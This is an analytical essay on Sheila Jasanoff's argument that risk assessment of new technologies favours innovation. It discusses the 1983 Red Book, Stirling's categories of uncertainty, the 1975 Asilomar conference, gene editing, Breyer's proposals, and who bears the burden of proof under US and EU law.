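# Sheila Jasanoff on bias in the risk assessment of new technologies

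## What risk assessment is and why Jasanoff objects to it

Risk assessment is the formal estimate of how likely and how severe the harms of a substance, product or technology are. Government agencies use it to decide whether a chemical may stay on the market or how much of it a factory may release. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science, technology and law at Harvard, has argued for decades that these estimates are less neutral than they look. In her view, assessors start from an idea of which future is worth having, assume a new technology will go ahead unless someone stops it, and accept its promised benefits more readily than its possible harms.

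Suppose a company wants to sell a new weedkiller. A risk assessor would ask whether it causes cancer or birth defects, relying mostly on evidence from rats and mice because hardly anyone has handled it yet. The assessor would then ask how the danger grows with the dose, how much of the compound will reach farm workers and people who eat the crop, and how many extra illnesses to expect. Someone should answer those questions before the product goes on sale. But the assessor would not ask whether farmers need another weedkiller, whether they could control the same weeds by changing what they plant, or whether the product suits large farms better than small ones. Nor would the assessor check the company's forecast of higher yields. Some of these matters may come up later, when officials weigh the cost of restricting the product, but others may never come up.

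### The 1983 model

The assessor's list of questions goes back to *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), a report by the National Research Council, the policy arm of the US National Academy of Sciences. Congress had asked for the study after critics attacked the scientific basis of federal agencies' decisions on saccharin, formaldehyde insulation, asbestos and other substances. A later council committee still treated the 1983 scheme as the pattern for current practice in *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994), and noted the earlier report's nickname, the Red Book.

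The scheme has four steps. The first, hazard identification, determines whether a chemical causes a particular health effect. Studies of exposed people give the most convincing evidence, but they are scarce, and for a new product they do not exist. Assessors therefore rely on animal experiments, quick laboratory tests for genetic damage, and similarities between the molecule and known carcinogens.

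The next step, dose-response assessment, estimates how the probability of illness changes with the size of the dose. In the usual animal test of the time, one group received the highest dose it could tolerate, a second group half of that, and a third none. Regulators care about much smaller doses, and about risks somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. No affordable experiment can detect risks that small. The largest on record in 1983 used 24,000 animals, and its designers aimed only to find the dose that raises tumour incidence by 1 per cent. So the assessor fits a curve to a few points at high doses and uses it to estimate the risk at low ones. Several curves fit the points about equally well but give different risks at low doses. *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, the chapter that sets out the terms of the National Academies' report, gives an example in which three standard models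 were applied to one carcinogen. Their estimates of the dose that would cause cancer in one rat in a million were 0.03, 0.04 and 2.7 parts per billion, the highest ninety times the lowest.

In the third step, exposure assessment, assessors find out who is exposed to the substance, to how much of it, how often and for how long. The same solvent may be used outdoors or in a small closed room, and the people breathing it may include children or pregnant women. In the last step, risk characterisation, assessors combine the results of the second and third steps into an estimate of harm and state how uncertain it is. As an invented example, if the weedkiller adds 1 in 100,000 to each person's lifetime chance of cancer, and two million people take it in, the assessor should expect about twenty extra cancers.

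Deciding whether twenty is too many is part of what the committee called risk management, the choice among possible regulations. Officials making that choice consider the assessor's estimate alongside engineering, cost, politics and social concerns. The committee urged agencies to keep "a clear conceptual distinction" between risk assessment and risk management. Industry groups had proposed a science panel outside the regulatory agencies, but the committee rejected moving assessment to a separate organisation, partly because assessors and managers need to talk to each other.

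In *The Songlines of Risk*, Jasanoff (1999) credited the council with the doctrine that technical assessment should be "cleanly separated" from political management, in a sequence of largely non-intersecting steps. This is a little harsher than the council's text supports. The committee had written that the two interact in practice, and had conceded that assessors make policy choices inside the assessment. It counted 25 points in hazard identification, and 13 in dose-response assessment, at which the assessor must make a judgment, often because the science does not settle the answer. For example, assessors must decide whether benign tumours should count as heavily as malignant ones, and whether a positive study should outweigh a negative one of the same quality. An assessor who would rather overprotect the public can always pick the option that gives the higher risk. The committee called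 such choices "risk assessment policy" and admitted that they can rest on "a mixture of fact, experience (often called intuition), and personal values".

The committee and Jasanoff agree that values enter risk assessment, but they disagree about where. The committee thinks values fill gaps in the data, and that the best remedy is more data. Jasanoff thinks they also enter earlier, in framing, when, before measuring anything, people choose which questions, harms and alternatives an assessment will consider. Even with a perfect dose-response curve for the weedkiller, someone would still have to decide whether to compare it with a different way of farming. Jasanoff also thinks the committee's admission that values play a part has been forgotten. In *Back from the Brink* (2017), she wrote that the 1983 report labelled risk assessment a "science", and that regulators still think of it that way,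 although the work must mix facts with judgments that depend on public values.

### Risk and three other kinds of not knowing

When Jasanoff described the technocratic approach in a talk that the STEPS Centre, a research centre in Sussex, reported, she put at its heart a definition of risk as the probability of harm and the magnitude of harm. The usual way to combine the two is to multiply and add. If a product can lead to n different harms, and harm number i has probability pᵢ and magnitude mᵢ, then

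expected harm = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + … + pₙmₙ

The sum is easy to calculate, but it is hard to produce the complete list of harms, the probability of each, and the common scale for measuring them that it requires.

Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, sorts incomplete knowledge by which of these inputs is missing. His 2010 *Nature* article, *Keep it complex*, and a later essay use the same four terms. He uses "risk" only for cases in which people know both what can happen and how probable it is. Road safety is an example, because officials have long records of crashes, the types of crash are familiar, and next year will probably look much like this one. Stirling accepts formal risk methods for road safety, familiar diseases and consumer products in normal use, though he warns of surprises even in these areas.

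Uncertainty, in a sense that goes back to the economist Frank Knight in 1921, means that people can list the possible outcomes but have no firm basis for their probabilities. Stirling's *Politics in the language of uncertainty* gives the example of a large release of radioactivity from a nuclear reactor. Everyone knew it could happen, and safety models put it at less than once in a million years for a given reactor. After Chernobyl and the three meltdowns at Fukushima, the record suggested a rate worse than once in 4,000 reactor-years, which is at least 250 times as often. This newer estimate is better but still rough, because it rests on four meltdowns, three of them caused by the same tsunami, so the problem was more than a bad estimate of a known kind of risk. Stirling's point is that officials could not tell from the models' exact-looking figure how little evidence supported it.

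Ambiguity arises when people disagree about the outcomes themselves, including what counts as a harm or a benefit, how to group the effects, and which options to compare. With genetically modified crops, one adviser may ask whether the crop is safe, another whether it is worse than what farmers grow now, and a third which way of farming is best. All three can accept the same field data and still give different advice. In 1999 Stirling and colleagues studied leading British science advisers on genetically modified crops, using a scoring method that shows how a person's ranking of the options depends on how that person framed them.

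Ignorance means not knowing which outcomes are possible. Manufacturers and regulators long regarded chlorofluorocarbons, the gases in old refrigerators and spray cans, as inert and harmless. Damage to the ozone layer was not on their list of possible harms, even as an unlikely one. An institution can be ignorant in this sense even when some people in or around it are not. Stirling notes that dissenters warned about the ozone layer before anyone formally classed the danger as a possible risk.

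The four terms describe states of knowledge, and a single product can involve all of them. For the weedkiller, the rate at which farm workers spill chemicals on themselves may be a risk in the strict sense. Its chance of causing cancer at very low doses is closer to uncertainty. Whether fewer wild flowers at the edge of a field count as a harm is ambiguous. And there may be some effect that nobody has thought of. A formal assessment handles the first well and can put wide margins around the second. It has no natural place for the last two, and a final number stated with confidence can hide their absence. Stirling collected 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. The field was mature and many authors reported little or no uncertainty, but the studies' results differed by many orders of magnitude and together could support almost any ranking of the technologies.

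### Jasanoff's three claims

Jasanoff was born in Kolkata in 1944. She studied mathematics at Harvard, took a doctorate in linguistics there and then a law degree, and practised environmental law in Boston for two years. At Cornell she became the founding chair of a department of science and technology studies, a field that examines how science, technology and social institutions shape each other. She moved to Harvard's Kennedy School in 1998, where she founded and directs a programme in the same field. Falling Walls' *Sheila Jasanoff*, a profile from a Berlin science foundation, lists more than 130 articles and chapters and more than 15 books that she has written or edited. Much of this work compares how the United States, Britain, Germany, India and the European Union decide what to believe about the same hazards. In 2022 she won the Holberg Prize, a major international award in the humanities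 and social sciences.

Jasanoff criticizes risk assessment in several texts. Jasanoff (2003) called predictive methods that suggest more control than they deliver "technologies of hubris", and the methods she would use alongside them "technologies of humility". *The Ethics of Invention* (2016) contains the broadest version of her criticism. In *Innovation's Dark Side*, a review of the book for engineering educators in ASEE Prism, Robin Tatu reported that Jasanoff finds "a strong bias in favor of technological advancement" in assessments. That is a fair short summary, but "bias" here could mean at least three things.

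Jasanoff's first claim is that a risk assessment contains a view of what future is desirable. By choosing which harms to count and which alternatives to ignore, assessors take a position on how people ought to live, even if they don't notice. In 1999 she asked which "alternative conceptions of the good society" are overlooked when a government bases its environmental policy on formal risk analysis.

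The second claim is that there is a presumption in favour of change, a stated or tacit rule that a new technology goes ahead unless someone shows that it is harmful. The phrase "presumption in favour of change" summarises Jasanoff's position and is not a quotation. In passages from her 2016 book that Goñi quotes in *Socio-epistemological challenges of democratic innovation* (2019), she writes that people presume innovation "to be a good in itself", and that they should consider "not just the value of change but also that of continuity". A *Nature* review of the book, excerpted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Book Review* (2016), traces the neglect of ethics partly to the same half-conscious belief.

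The third claim is that people believe in benefits more readily than in harms. This report calls this evidential asymmetry, which means accepting one kind of claim on weaker evidence than another. Jasanoff writes of experts for whom "what cannot (yet) be done is not considered worth worrying about", and she argues that significant risks can go unnoticed for a long time because nobody adds up the harms to individual lives. Both remarks concern only harms. Goñi makes the comparison with benefits most clearly, taking Jasanoff to mean that people do not present the failures of innovation as rigorously as its successes. Jasanoff's quoted words support this claim less well than they support the other two.

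Each claim can be true while the others are false. A ministry might want the countryside to stay as it is, so its assessors count every lost hedgerow as a harm of the weedkiller. Their assessment contains a view of the desirable future, but the default is no change. Another country's law might let any weedkiller go on sale until someone shows that it is dangerous, while its agency demands field trials of yield as careful as the trials of toxicity. Change is then the default, but the standard of evidence is even. A law could also forbid all sales without a licence, while the licensing officials take the company's yield figures on trust and send every finding of cancer back for a second study. The default is then no change, but the standard of evidence is uneven. The officials might treat the evidence this way from habit, or because the company's figures arrive first and in better order, without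 having any picture of the future in mind.

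## How a risk assessment takes a view of the future that is wanted

Jasanoff never sets out her first claim as a formal argument, but a reader can assemble one from her texts:

1. Assessors have to select the questions they will answer, because they cannot study every effect of a technology.
2. Their selection depends on what they take the technology to be for.
3. To say what a technology is for is to make a judgement about a desirable future.
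4. People seldom assess that judgement.

If all four statements are true, a risk assessment usually rests on somebody's view of a desirable future that nobody has checked.

Few would deny that assessors must choose what goes into an assessment. Lippard (2010), in *Politics and science in risk assessment*, compares this choice with a scientist's choice of research problem, which the philosopher Heather Douglas treats as a matter of values.

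The link between questions and purpose is weaker. Whether a rat develops a tumour does not depend on what the weedkiller is for. Purpose matters more when assessors choose what to compare the product with and whose losses to count. Jasanoff (2023), in *Jasanoff on science, technology and human rights*, gives the example of engineered crops. If the aim is to feed the world, scientific evidence that a crop is safe may seem reason enough to promote it. Someone who also wants small farms to survive would ask whether the crop favours industrial-scale agriculture. But statutes, budgets and available methods also narrow an assessment, and a toxicologist may ignore small farms only because the law requires nothing more than a cancer test. Jasanoff could fairly answer that the legislators then made the judgement, but in that case the view of the future lies in the law rather than in the assessment.

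Inferring a desirable future from a technology's purpose is sound and often harmless. A malaria drug is meant to bring about a world with less malaria, and nobody objects to that. The inference matters only when people want different futures.

The record is mixed on whether anyone examines the purpose of a new technology. In *Technologies of Humility*, Jasanoff (2003) would ask of almost any enterprise that aims to change society what it is for, who will suffer, who benefits, and how anyone can know. As evidence that governments avoid such questions, she notes that European policymakers briefly debated a "fourth hurdle" for biotechnology, a test of its social and economic impact, then dropped it. In 1995 the US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which arguably had a duty to study such impacts. But she also reports that the US National Science Foundation now tells reviewers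 to judge the wider social implications of research proposals.

*CRISPR Democracy* (2015), which Jasanoff wrote with the bioethics scholar J. Benjamin Hurlbut and the biomedical engineer Krishanu Saha for *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes a German debate over whether doctors may test embryos for genetic disease before implanting them. In 2011, thirteen members of the national ethics council would have allowed the tests under strict conditions, and eleven would have forbidden them under any circumstances. Parliament followed the thirteen. So public bodies do sometimes judge a technology's purpose, but usually outside the risk assessment.

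### Causation, agency and uncertainty

In *The Songlines of Risk*, Jasanoff looked for value judgements in the calculation itself by examining its assumptions about causation, agency and uncertainty. She took her title from a travel book by Bruce Chatwin, in which Aboriginal Australians hold that the land does not exist until people have seen and sung it. She proposed that formal risk assessment plays a similar role in industrial societies, where a vague threat becomes real to officials once someone can express it in that form.

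Assessors usually treat causation as a straight line from one substance to one disease. By 1999 their models had improved to represent cancer as a process with several stages and allow for differences in susceptibility. But they rarely covered people who take in a chemical by several routes, or chemicals that do more damage together than apart. They gave too little weight to habits that raise the danger for particular groups, such as smoking among asbestos workers. A single total could also conceal the risks to children, old people, and poor neighbourhoods with several sources of pollution. Jasanoff thinks these omissions make regulators underestimate risk. But she also cites the biochemist Bruce Ames, who argued that most industrial chemicals matter far less than identical or similar substances that occur naturally in food. If he is right, a model that leaves out diet overstates the danger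 from industry.

Assessors also tend to locate risk in things and to treat human behaviour as merely making it worse. Jasanoff attributes this to things being easier to manage than people. The American gun lobby's slogan is that people, not guns, kill people, and she grants that this is the more complex account of how a shooting happens. But after a gunman killed schoolchildren at Dunblane in Scotland, supporters of gun control could make the simpler argument that without guns, it no longer matters whether anyone can restrain the killers.

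Her example of what this habit hides is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission of inquiry, made headlines by demonstrating what freezing water did to a rubber seal from the booster rocket. The commission as a whole blamed managers who had failed to pass the engineers' concerns upward. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later concluded that no single person or group was necessarily to blame, because the organisation kept each of them from seeing the whole decision. A table of failure rates for rubber seals would include neither the managers' conduct nor the effect of the organisation on what each person could see.

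Jasanoff compared two papers on scientific uncertainty. In 1992 the American ecologist Simon Levin urged his colleagues to describe uncertainty more boldly, so that decisions would have proper scientific input. In 1993 Brian Wynne and Sue Mayer asked British scientists to admit that science has no means of knowing some things. In Jasanoff's view, people who call something uncertain admit that they don't know it but also imply that they have the means to find out. An expert who puts a number on uncertainty has therefore partly accepted Levin's position, perhaps without noticing the alternative. Jasanoff attributes the difference between the papers to national traditions of justifying political decisions, but two papers are weak evidence for that explanation.

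These examples leave little doubt that assessors select what to consider, but they are weaker evidence that a risk assessment takes a view of the future that is wanted. The preference for managing things over managing people might reflect a view of how to run a society, or it might just be convenient.

### Technologies of hubris

Four years later Jasanoff described what goes wrong when governments rely on such methods. She called them "technologies of hubris", a group that includes risk assessment, cost-benefit analysis and climate modelling, and argued that they have three limits.

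One bias is blindness to the unknown. Analysts concentrate on well-defined, short-term risks and neglect vague, long-term ones, especially in cultures with a lot of faith in technology. Their technical skill then gives the false impression that they have thought of everything. STEPS Centre's *DSA Day 3*, the report of one of Jasanoff's talks, gives the example of the twin towers in New York. Before September 2001, risk assessors saw the towers as an office building and not as a military or symbolic target, even though terrorists had attacked them before. Engineers who calculated what stresses the towers could stand had not considered an aircraft full of fuel and people. Jasanoff blamed the limited imagination of the people involved. The example is easy to pick in hindsight, though. Assessors who had listed every conceivable attack on every tall building would have had no obvious way to rank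 them.

Predictive methods also pre-empt political debate. Someone who objects to a chemical plant has to put the objection in the assessors' terms, or the assessors will set it aside. Experts decide where objective analysis ends and politics begins, and outsiders rarely get to dispute that decision. Objections to a technology's purpose, and so to the future it is meant to bring about, are especially likely to be set aside because they can't be expressed as probabilities.

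The remaining limit is that analysts are bad at taking in criticism from outside their starting assumptions. Toxicologists have repeatedly refined their tests of single chemicals, although people are exposed to many chemicals at once. After the gas leak at Bhopal in India, the chemical industry improved its accounting and risk communication, but nobody developed a method for assessing what happens when a company moves a technology into a very different industrial culture.

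### Sociotechnical imaginaries

The desired future in a risk assessment could be that of a single assessor or of the company that makes the product. In her later work, Jasanoff attributes desired futures to whole societies. She calls them sociotechnical imaginaries, which are publicly shared visions of a desirable future that people expect to reach through science and technology. She led a project comparing these visions across countries, which the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society dates to 2007. In 2015, she and Sang-Hyun Kim published an edited book on them, *Dreamscapes of Modernity*.

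An earlier paper, *New Modernities* (Jasanoff 2002), examines an American case, *Science – The Endless Frontier*. In this 1945 report, the presidential adviser Vannevar Bush argued that public money for basic research would eventually bring jobs, better technology and greater welfare. Later analysts attacked his simple picture of how research becomes products. Few policymakers questioned whether research leads to a better society, since politicians could point to promises that had been kept. Church bells rang across America at the news of a polio remedy in 1955, and the moon landing of 1969 became a symbol of what a determined nation could do.

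The concept explains how a judgement that nobody consciously made can shape an assessment. An assessor who shares a vision of progress with colleagues, ministers and neighbours will take it for common sense. But Jasanoff observes in a 2023 essay that people are not equally able to imagine and build other futures, so what passes for a public vision may belong mainly to those with influence.

If a country's vision of the future shapes its risk assessments, countries with different visions should judge the same technology differently. In *The Songlines of Risk*, Jasanoff notes that the French tolerate nuclear power better than the Germans do, and that Americans are more receptive to biotechnology than Danes, Norwegians or Germans. These differences fit that prediction, but differences in industry or law could also explain them. The argument also risks being circular if a scholar infers a country's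 vision from its policies and then uses the vision to explain those policies.

### Asilomar, 1975

Jasanoff's most detailed example of how a wanted future determines which questions a risk assessment asks is the 1975 conference on recombinant DNA at Asilomar, California. Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was planning to combine genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, with genes from bacteria. He also planned to put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist in New York state, telephoned to object, and Berg postponed that step.

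By 1973 a new enzyme had made such joins much easier. In July 1974 a committee under Berg asked scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments, and they did. Berg told Discover that the request covered only three kinds of experiment: putting drug-resistance genes into microbes that cause disease, toxin genes into bacteria that live in people, and cancer genes into organisms that live in people.

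Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, reconstructed the conference day by day. Berg made the final decisions on the guest list. About 150 scientists came, some 90 of them American and most of them molecular biologists. A few lawyers also spoke, and 16 journalists agreed to file no stories until the conference ended. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by saying they had to decide which experiments scientists should do and what precautions to take first. If they could not agree, he said, there was nobody else to turn to.

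Three working groups reported, one on bacteria and the viruses that infect them, one on animal viruses, and one on DNA from higher organisms. The last group named three ways such DNA might do harm. A gene might cause its bacterium to make a toxin, it might make the bacterium more virulent or able to live in new places, or the inserted DNA might itself get into a plant or an animal and change its cells. As the scientists described them, these dangers would reach the public only if something left the laboratory, so the natural remedy was to keep it in. They already had physical containment, which meant secure rooms and careful handling. On the second day the British-based biologist Sydney Brenner led a session on biological containment, the design of strains that could not survive outside. One group of virus specialists worked late that night and had drafted a safer design by morning.

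Participants paid much less attention to whether work should resume at all. On the third day they received an open letter from Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, asking them to continue the pause until the public had a larger say, but they did not formally discuss it. That evening the lawyers warned them about lawsuits and government regulators, which made them more determined to settle the matter themselves. On the last morning Brenner asked whether they agreed with the statement "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over", and an overwhelming majority did. Only four or five people opposed the final document, including James Watson, who had wanted fewer restrictions. The next day a new committee of the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, adopted the document as interim rules for federally supported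 laboratories.

Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha listed three omissions from the conference's agenda in a 2015 article carried by the Wisconsin Institute for Discovery: the release of engineered organisms into the environment, their use as weapons, and the ethics of engineering human beings. The conference dealt with release only by prohibiting it. Their longer essay adds industrial production, patents, and the effects on farmers, consumers and food supplies. Charles Weiner, a historian of science quoted by the campaign site GMWatch (2025), said the conference focused "on the means, not the ends".

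The argument revived when biologists began to use CRISPR, a cheap and precise method of editing genes. In March 2015 a group that included Baltimore and Berg called for a worldwide moratorium on genetic changes that children would inherit. The US National Academies planned an international summit and invoked Asilomar as a precedent. Jasanoff and her co-authors objected to the precedent in an essay in Issues in Science and Technology. They criticized a line from a 2008 essay in which Berg credited the conference with allowing geneticists to "push research to its limits without endangering public health". They identified two assumptions in that line: that geneticists have a right to go as far as they can, and that only a danger that experts can define in technical terms is a reason to stop them.

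On this reading, the wanted future was one in which the research went ahead. The assessment focused on containment because escape was the obstacle that biologists knew how to remove. The solution, four levels of physical containment and three of biological, was equally narrow. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy "in private". The excluded matters came back later, most bitterly in the disputes over genetically modified crops. The essay also points out that insulin, the first big medical product of the technique, was still too expensive for some Americans 35 years on, a problem that an assessment limited to the escape of bacteria could not address.

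Berg had answered much of this 20 years earlier in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995), written with Maxine Singer, another of the organisers. They conceded that the meeting had set aside ethics and law, but said the organisers had done so deliberately, partly for lack of time and partly because the applications were "so speculative" and certainly not imminent. They said the urgent matter was public health, and scientists had done millions of experiments with no documented hazard to the public. The rules began strict and loosened as evidence came in, until most of the experiments needed no regulation.

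The safety record is good evidence that the scientists were not reckless, but it cannot show that the questions they left out were unimportant. The argument that it was too early to consider those questions is stronger, since nobody in 1975 could have judged a patent on a seed that did not exist. It is weaker for commerce in general, because *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) shows that the prospect of gene cloning was already causing controversy over commercialisation in the 1970s. A crowded agenda is a reason to postpone a question, but somebody still has to decide when to return to it.

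Asilomar fits poorly with a reading of Jasanoff in which assessors understate danger. The organisers asked speakers to play down the benefits. Biologists had stopped their own experiments over a harm that no one had observed and that, by Berg and Singer's account, almost no one still believed in by 1995. They were stricter about escaping microbes than the evidence later justified. Jasanoff's claim still holds, because people can be strict about one kind of harm while assuming that the work will resume. But it holds only as a claim about which questions they asked, and does not support the idea that they weighed the answers unfairly.

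### Every inquiry needs a frame

Every inquiry leaves things out, because an assessor who tried to study everything would never finish. Omissions alone are not evidence of bias in an agenda or a rat study. A critic must also show that the omissions favour one side, or that people chose a bad frame when a better one was available.

Jasanoff accepts that assessors need frames, and that disagreement over them is virtually unavoidable when facts are uncertain. She objects that few governments have a systematic way of revising the first frame. In a 2015 essay, she and her co-authors favour an alternative from a 1996 report by the National Research Council, which also produced the Red Book. Analysts study a question, officials and the public discuss the findings and whether it was the right question, and the analysts begin again with a better one. The essay's example is the European "right to be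 forgotten", which lets people ask search engines to remove certain links about them. Users in the 1990s could hardly have demanded it, because they had not yet lived with a permanent record of trivial things they had done. The demand came after about 20 years of experience.

This turns a complaint about bias into a good complaint about procedure, but it does not establish when a frame is too narrow. We can say that testing chemicals one at a time is too narrow because people take in many at once. We have no comparable fact against which to check a purpose. It is also unclear how often to reopen the question. In 1999 Jasanoff approved of the idea that the need for a decision, not final scientific proof, should end the process, but either side in a dispute may keep asking for another round if it expects to lose this one. In 2003 she conceded that openness can inflame a controversy, as each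 side picks apart the other's position, and she called the force of her own proposals "untested".

The way assessors frame a risk can bias the result in either direction. Assessors who ignore combined exposures make industry look safer than it is, while those who ignore natural chemicals in food make it look more dangerous, if Ames is right. To show that risk assessments generally favour new technology, someone would have to count how many err in each direction.

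### Breyer's insulated experts

Stephen Breyer, a federal judge who joined the Supreme Court in 1994, drew almost the opposite lesson from the failures of regulation in lectures at Harvard in 1992. As Jasanoff summarises his argument in *The Songlines of Risk*, agencies have tunnel vision and regulate negligible risks at enormous cost, irrational public fears drive the agenda and distort national priorities, and political pressure and badly designed institutions produce inconsistent results. Breyer cited a chart by the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues, which shows that people rank unfamiliar risks above familiar ones regardless of the statistics.

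Breyer's remedy was a new group inside the executive branch, with broad authority, high prestige and some independence, to make decisions on technical risks more uniform and rational across government. He answered the complaint that this was undemocratic by arguing that public trust follows from doing an important job well, as the American military had found in the 1980s. If Breyer is right, public opinion is a large part of the problem, and a wider discussion of the frame would introduce more error.

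Jasanoff answered with the history of the Environmental Protection Agency, which Breyer admired. Insulation had not earned the agency much respect. By the early 1980s lawsuits and political attacks had badly damaged its credibility, and it had to seek outside scientific advice and let the public see more of how it took that advice. She added that people differ about what counts as success. Suppose Breyer's group moved money from cleaning up waste dumps to vaccinating children. Someone who counts lives saved per dollar might call that a success, but someone who thinks no company has the right to poison a town's water would call it a failure, and the group could not settle the disagreement with its expertise.

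This is a strong reply about trust and values, but it does not address Breyer's claim about accuracy. An agency can lose the public's confidence and still estimate risks correctly, and if officials spend money on a tiny risk because voters fear it, people may die of a larger one. Jasanoff has a better answer in *The Ethics of Invention*. In passages that Goñi quotes, she argues that industrial workers may understand the risks of their workplace better than the engineers who designed it, and that the operator of a grain elevator knows things about storing and shipping seed that a geneticist does not. Experts who exclude such people lose facts as well as goodwill. But this knowledge comes from experience, so it gives no reason to defer to the public about unfamiliar risks, which are the ones Breyer thought the public misjudged.

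Sudall (2022), in *Constructive Critique*, lists Jasanoff among scholars who put lawyers above scientists' evidence. This is hard to reconcile with the 2015 essay, in which she and her co-authors call the reasons of science "essential to any good deliberation on gene editing". A fairer criticism is that the essay overcorrects. They write that public opposition to a technology reflects different ideas about how to live well with it, not technical misunderstanding. Often it does, but sometimes people are wrong about the facts, and neither the essay nor her reply to Breyer explains how an official should tell the difference. The official should widen the assessment if people oppose a gene-edited crop because it may drive out small farms, but should explain the science if they think that eating it will edit their own genes.

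## The presumption in favour of change

An official who asks the right questions about a new product may still get no answers. Suppose toxicologists have finished their studies of the weedkiller and cannot tell whether it harms bees. Almost any country would let the company sell it if they had found it safe, and most would restrict it if they had found it deadly, but countries differ when the studies are inconclusive. A presumption in favour of change allows the weedkiller to be sold, while the opposite presumption keeps it off the market until somebody finds out more.

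The presumption therefore matters only where evidence is missing or evenly balanced, and how often that happens depends on the standard of proof. Few products will reach the market by default if a regulator can block a sale with one worrying animal study, but a great many will if the regulator has to convince a court that they make people ill.

### A legal default, an agenda default and a value default

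Jasanoff criticises a legal rule, a habit of debate and a belief about progress, and a society can have any one of these without the others.

Under a legal default in favour of change, a company may sell a product until someone shows that it does harm. Albert Lin, an environmental lawyer at the University of California, Davis, wrote in *Prometheus Reimagined* (2013) that US laws have generally treated missing evidence of harm as presumptive proof that a technology is harmless. Jasanoff addresses this default less directly. In the passages of *The Ethics of Invention* that Goñi quotes, she describes risk assessment as analysis that comes "before citizens are exposed to grave widespread harm", which sounds like the reverse of the rule Lin describes. She also sees growing recognition that governments need "prior consent" for projects that could do great damage.

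Under an agenda default, people debate how to go ahead with a technology but never whether to. In her book, Jasanoff connects this habit with technological determinism, the theory that a technology, once invented, has a momentum nobody can stop. If machines follow their own logic, she writes, "little of moral consequence is left to debate".

Gene editing is her best example. In their Issues in Science and Technology essay, she and her co-authors quote the geneticist Craig Venter on editing human embryos: "the question is when, not if". In November 2018 a Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, announced the birth of two babies whose DNA he had edited. The US National Academies had earlier recommended that such work proceed only after a "broad societal consensus" on whether to do it. After his announcement, they and Britain's Royal Society set up a commission to design a "translational pathway" for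 it. In *Should We Alter the Human Genome?*, Jasanoff (2020) objected that this "prejudges the issue", because a small committee would set the conditions for work that nobody had yet agreed to allow.

The commission's report, later that year, was better than she had feared, because it recommended extensive public discussion before any country decided whether to permit the practice. Legislators had not treated the practice as inevitable either. Issues in Science and Technology's *Human Genome Editing* cites a 2014 survey of 39 countries, in which 25 had banned heritable editing by law and four more in guidelines. The United States effectively bans it, because Congress forbids officials to review proposed trials. The agenda default therefore fairly describes how some scientists talk about gene editing, but it is a poor description of what governments have done.

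One value default is the belief that innovation is good in itself, which Jasanoff says is common. In her 2009 essay *Governing innovation*, she describes asking her seminar at Harvard Law School whether there were any circumstances in which they would say no to innovation. The class went silent, and the student she was looking at shook his head. This was in the middle of a recession that ingenious financial products had helped to cause. One silent seminar is weak evidence, though, and some of the students may simply have been unsure what she meant.

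Jasanoff had given a better account of how the belief works a few years earlier, in *Citizens At Risk* (2002). She pointed out that if people regard accepting a new technology as natural, only resistance seems to need explaining, and they tend to explain it by ignorance or superstition. She quoted Madeleine Albright, who as US Secretary of State told American scientists in 2000 that science did not support the "Frankenfood" fears of some people abroad.

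"Good in itself" is ambiguous. It can mean that an innovation has value whatever its effects, which hardly anyone would defend, or, more loosely, that most innovations have done more good than harm and the next one probably will too. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, takes the second view. It argues that people adopt innovations willingly because the main effects are usually benefits, and that governments support research on that presumption. Jasanoff's criticism easily defeats the first claim, but to defeat the second she would need to count how many innovations have done more good than harm.

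Jasanoff's alternative is to value continuity as well as change (*The Ethics of Invention*, p. 58). In the same sentence, she asks people to consider quality of life as well as physical safety, and social justice as well as economic benefit, so continuity is one of several values and need not outweigh the others. She was more specific about continuity in her 2009 essay, complaining that ethics committees protect individual rights such as privacy but seldom consider "communal stability" or established ties of kinship.

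### The postwar bargain

In the 2009 essay, Jasanoff also traces how Americans came to expect so much of innovation. She reads Vannevar Bush's 1945 report as a contract between science and the state. The government would pay for basic research, while scientists chose the projects and judged one another's work. In return, the country would get a steady supply of discoveries and a highly trained workforce. Companies would pick the discoveries they could sell, and the state would step in again only after that, to remove products that failed tests of safety or efficacy. By the 1970s, one agency commonly promoted a technology while another regulated it. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 because it had been doing both for nuclear power.

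The order of events gives inventors an advantage. Regulators first see a technology after its designers have made the important choices, and Jasanoff thinks regulators tend to share the producer's view of its purpose. Consumers, who come later still, can refuse a finished product, as Americans refused Ford's Edsel in the 1950s, but they have no say in its design. Even if nobody believes that innovation is good, people may end up discussing only how to proceed because they joined the discussion too late to ask anything else.

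The bargain also included the belief that a government would serve the public by supporting science, so its two roles could never conflict. Jasanoff finds the same belief in a speech President Obama gave on 9 March 2009. He was lifting limits on federal money for stem cell research, and spoke of regenerating severed spinal cords and sparing children a lifetime of needles.

This seems historically accurate for the United States in about 1960. Jasanoff thinks the presumption had weakened by the early 2000s, after Bhopal, Chernobyl and the damage to the ozone layer, and that Europeans had been more ambivalent from the start because they had seen more of what wartime technology could do. The bargain also left the legal default open. Bush's scheme had room for a final safety test but didn't settle how strict it should be, and Congress has made it very strict for some products and very lenient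 for others.

### Who must show what, and when

American and European law divide the work of proof as follows.

| Product | Who must show what | When |
|---|---|---|
| US medicines, since 1962 | The maker must show that the drug is safe and that it works | Before sale |
| US pesticides | The maker must show that the risks are reasonable in light of the benefits | Before sale |
| New US industrial chemicals, 1976–2016 | The regulator had to find grounds for concern | Within 90 days of the maker's notice, or 180 with an extension |
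| New US industrial chemicals, since 2016 | The regulator must find that unreasonable risk is unlikely, or else impose limits | Before manufacture |
| Existing US industrial chemicals, before and after 2016 | The regulator must show an unreasonable risk | While sales continue |
| EU chemicals under REACH, since 2007 | The maker or importer must supply safety data; officials must show an unacceptable risk if they want a restriction | Data before sale; restriction at any time |
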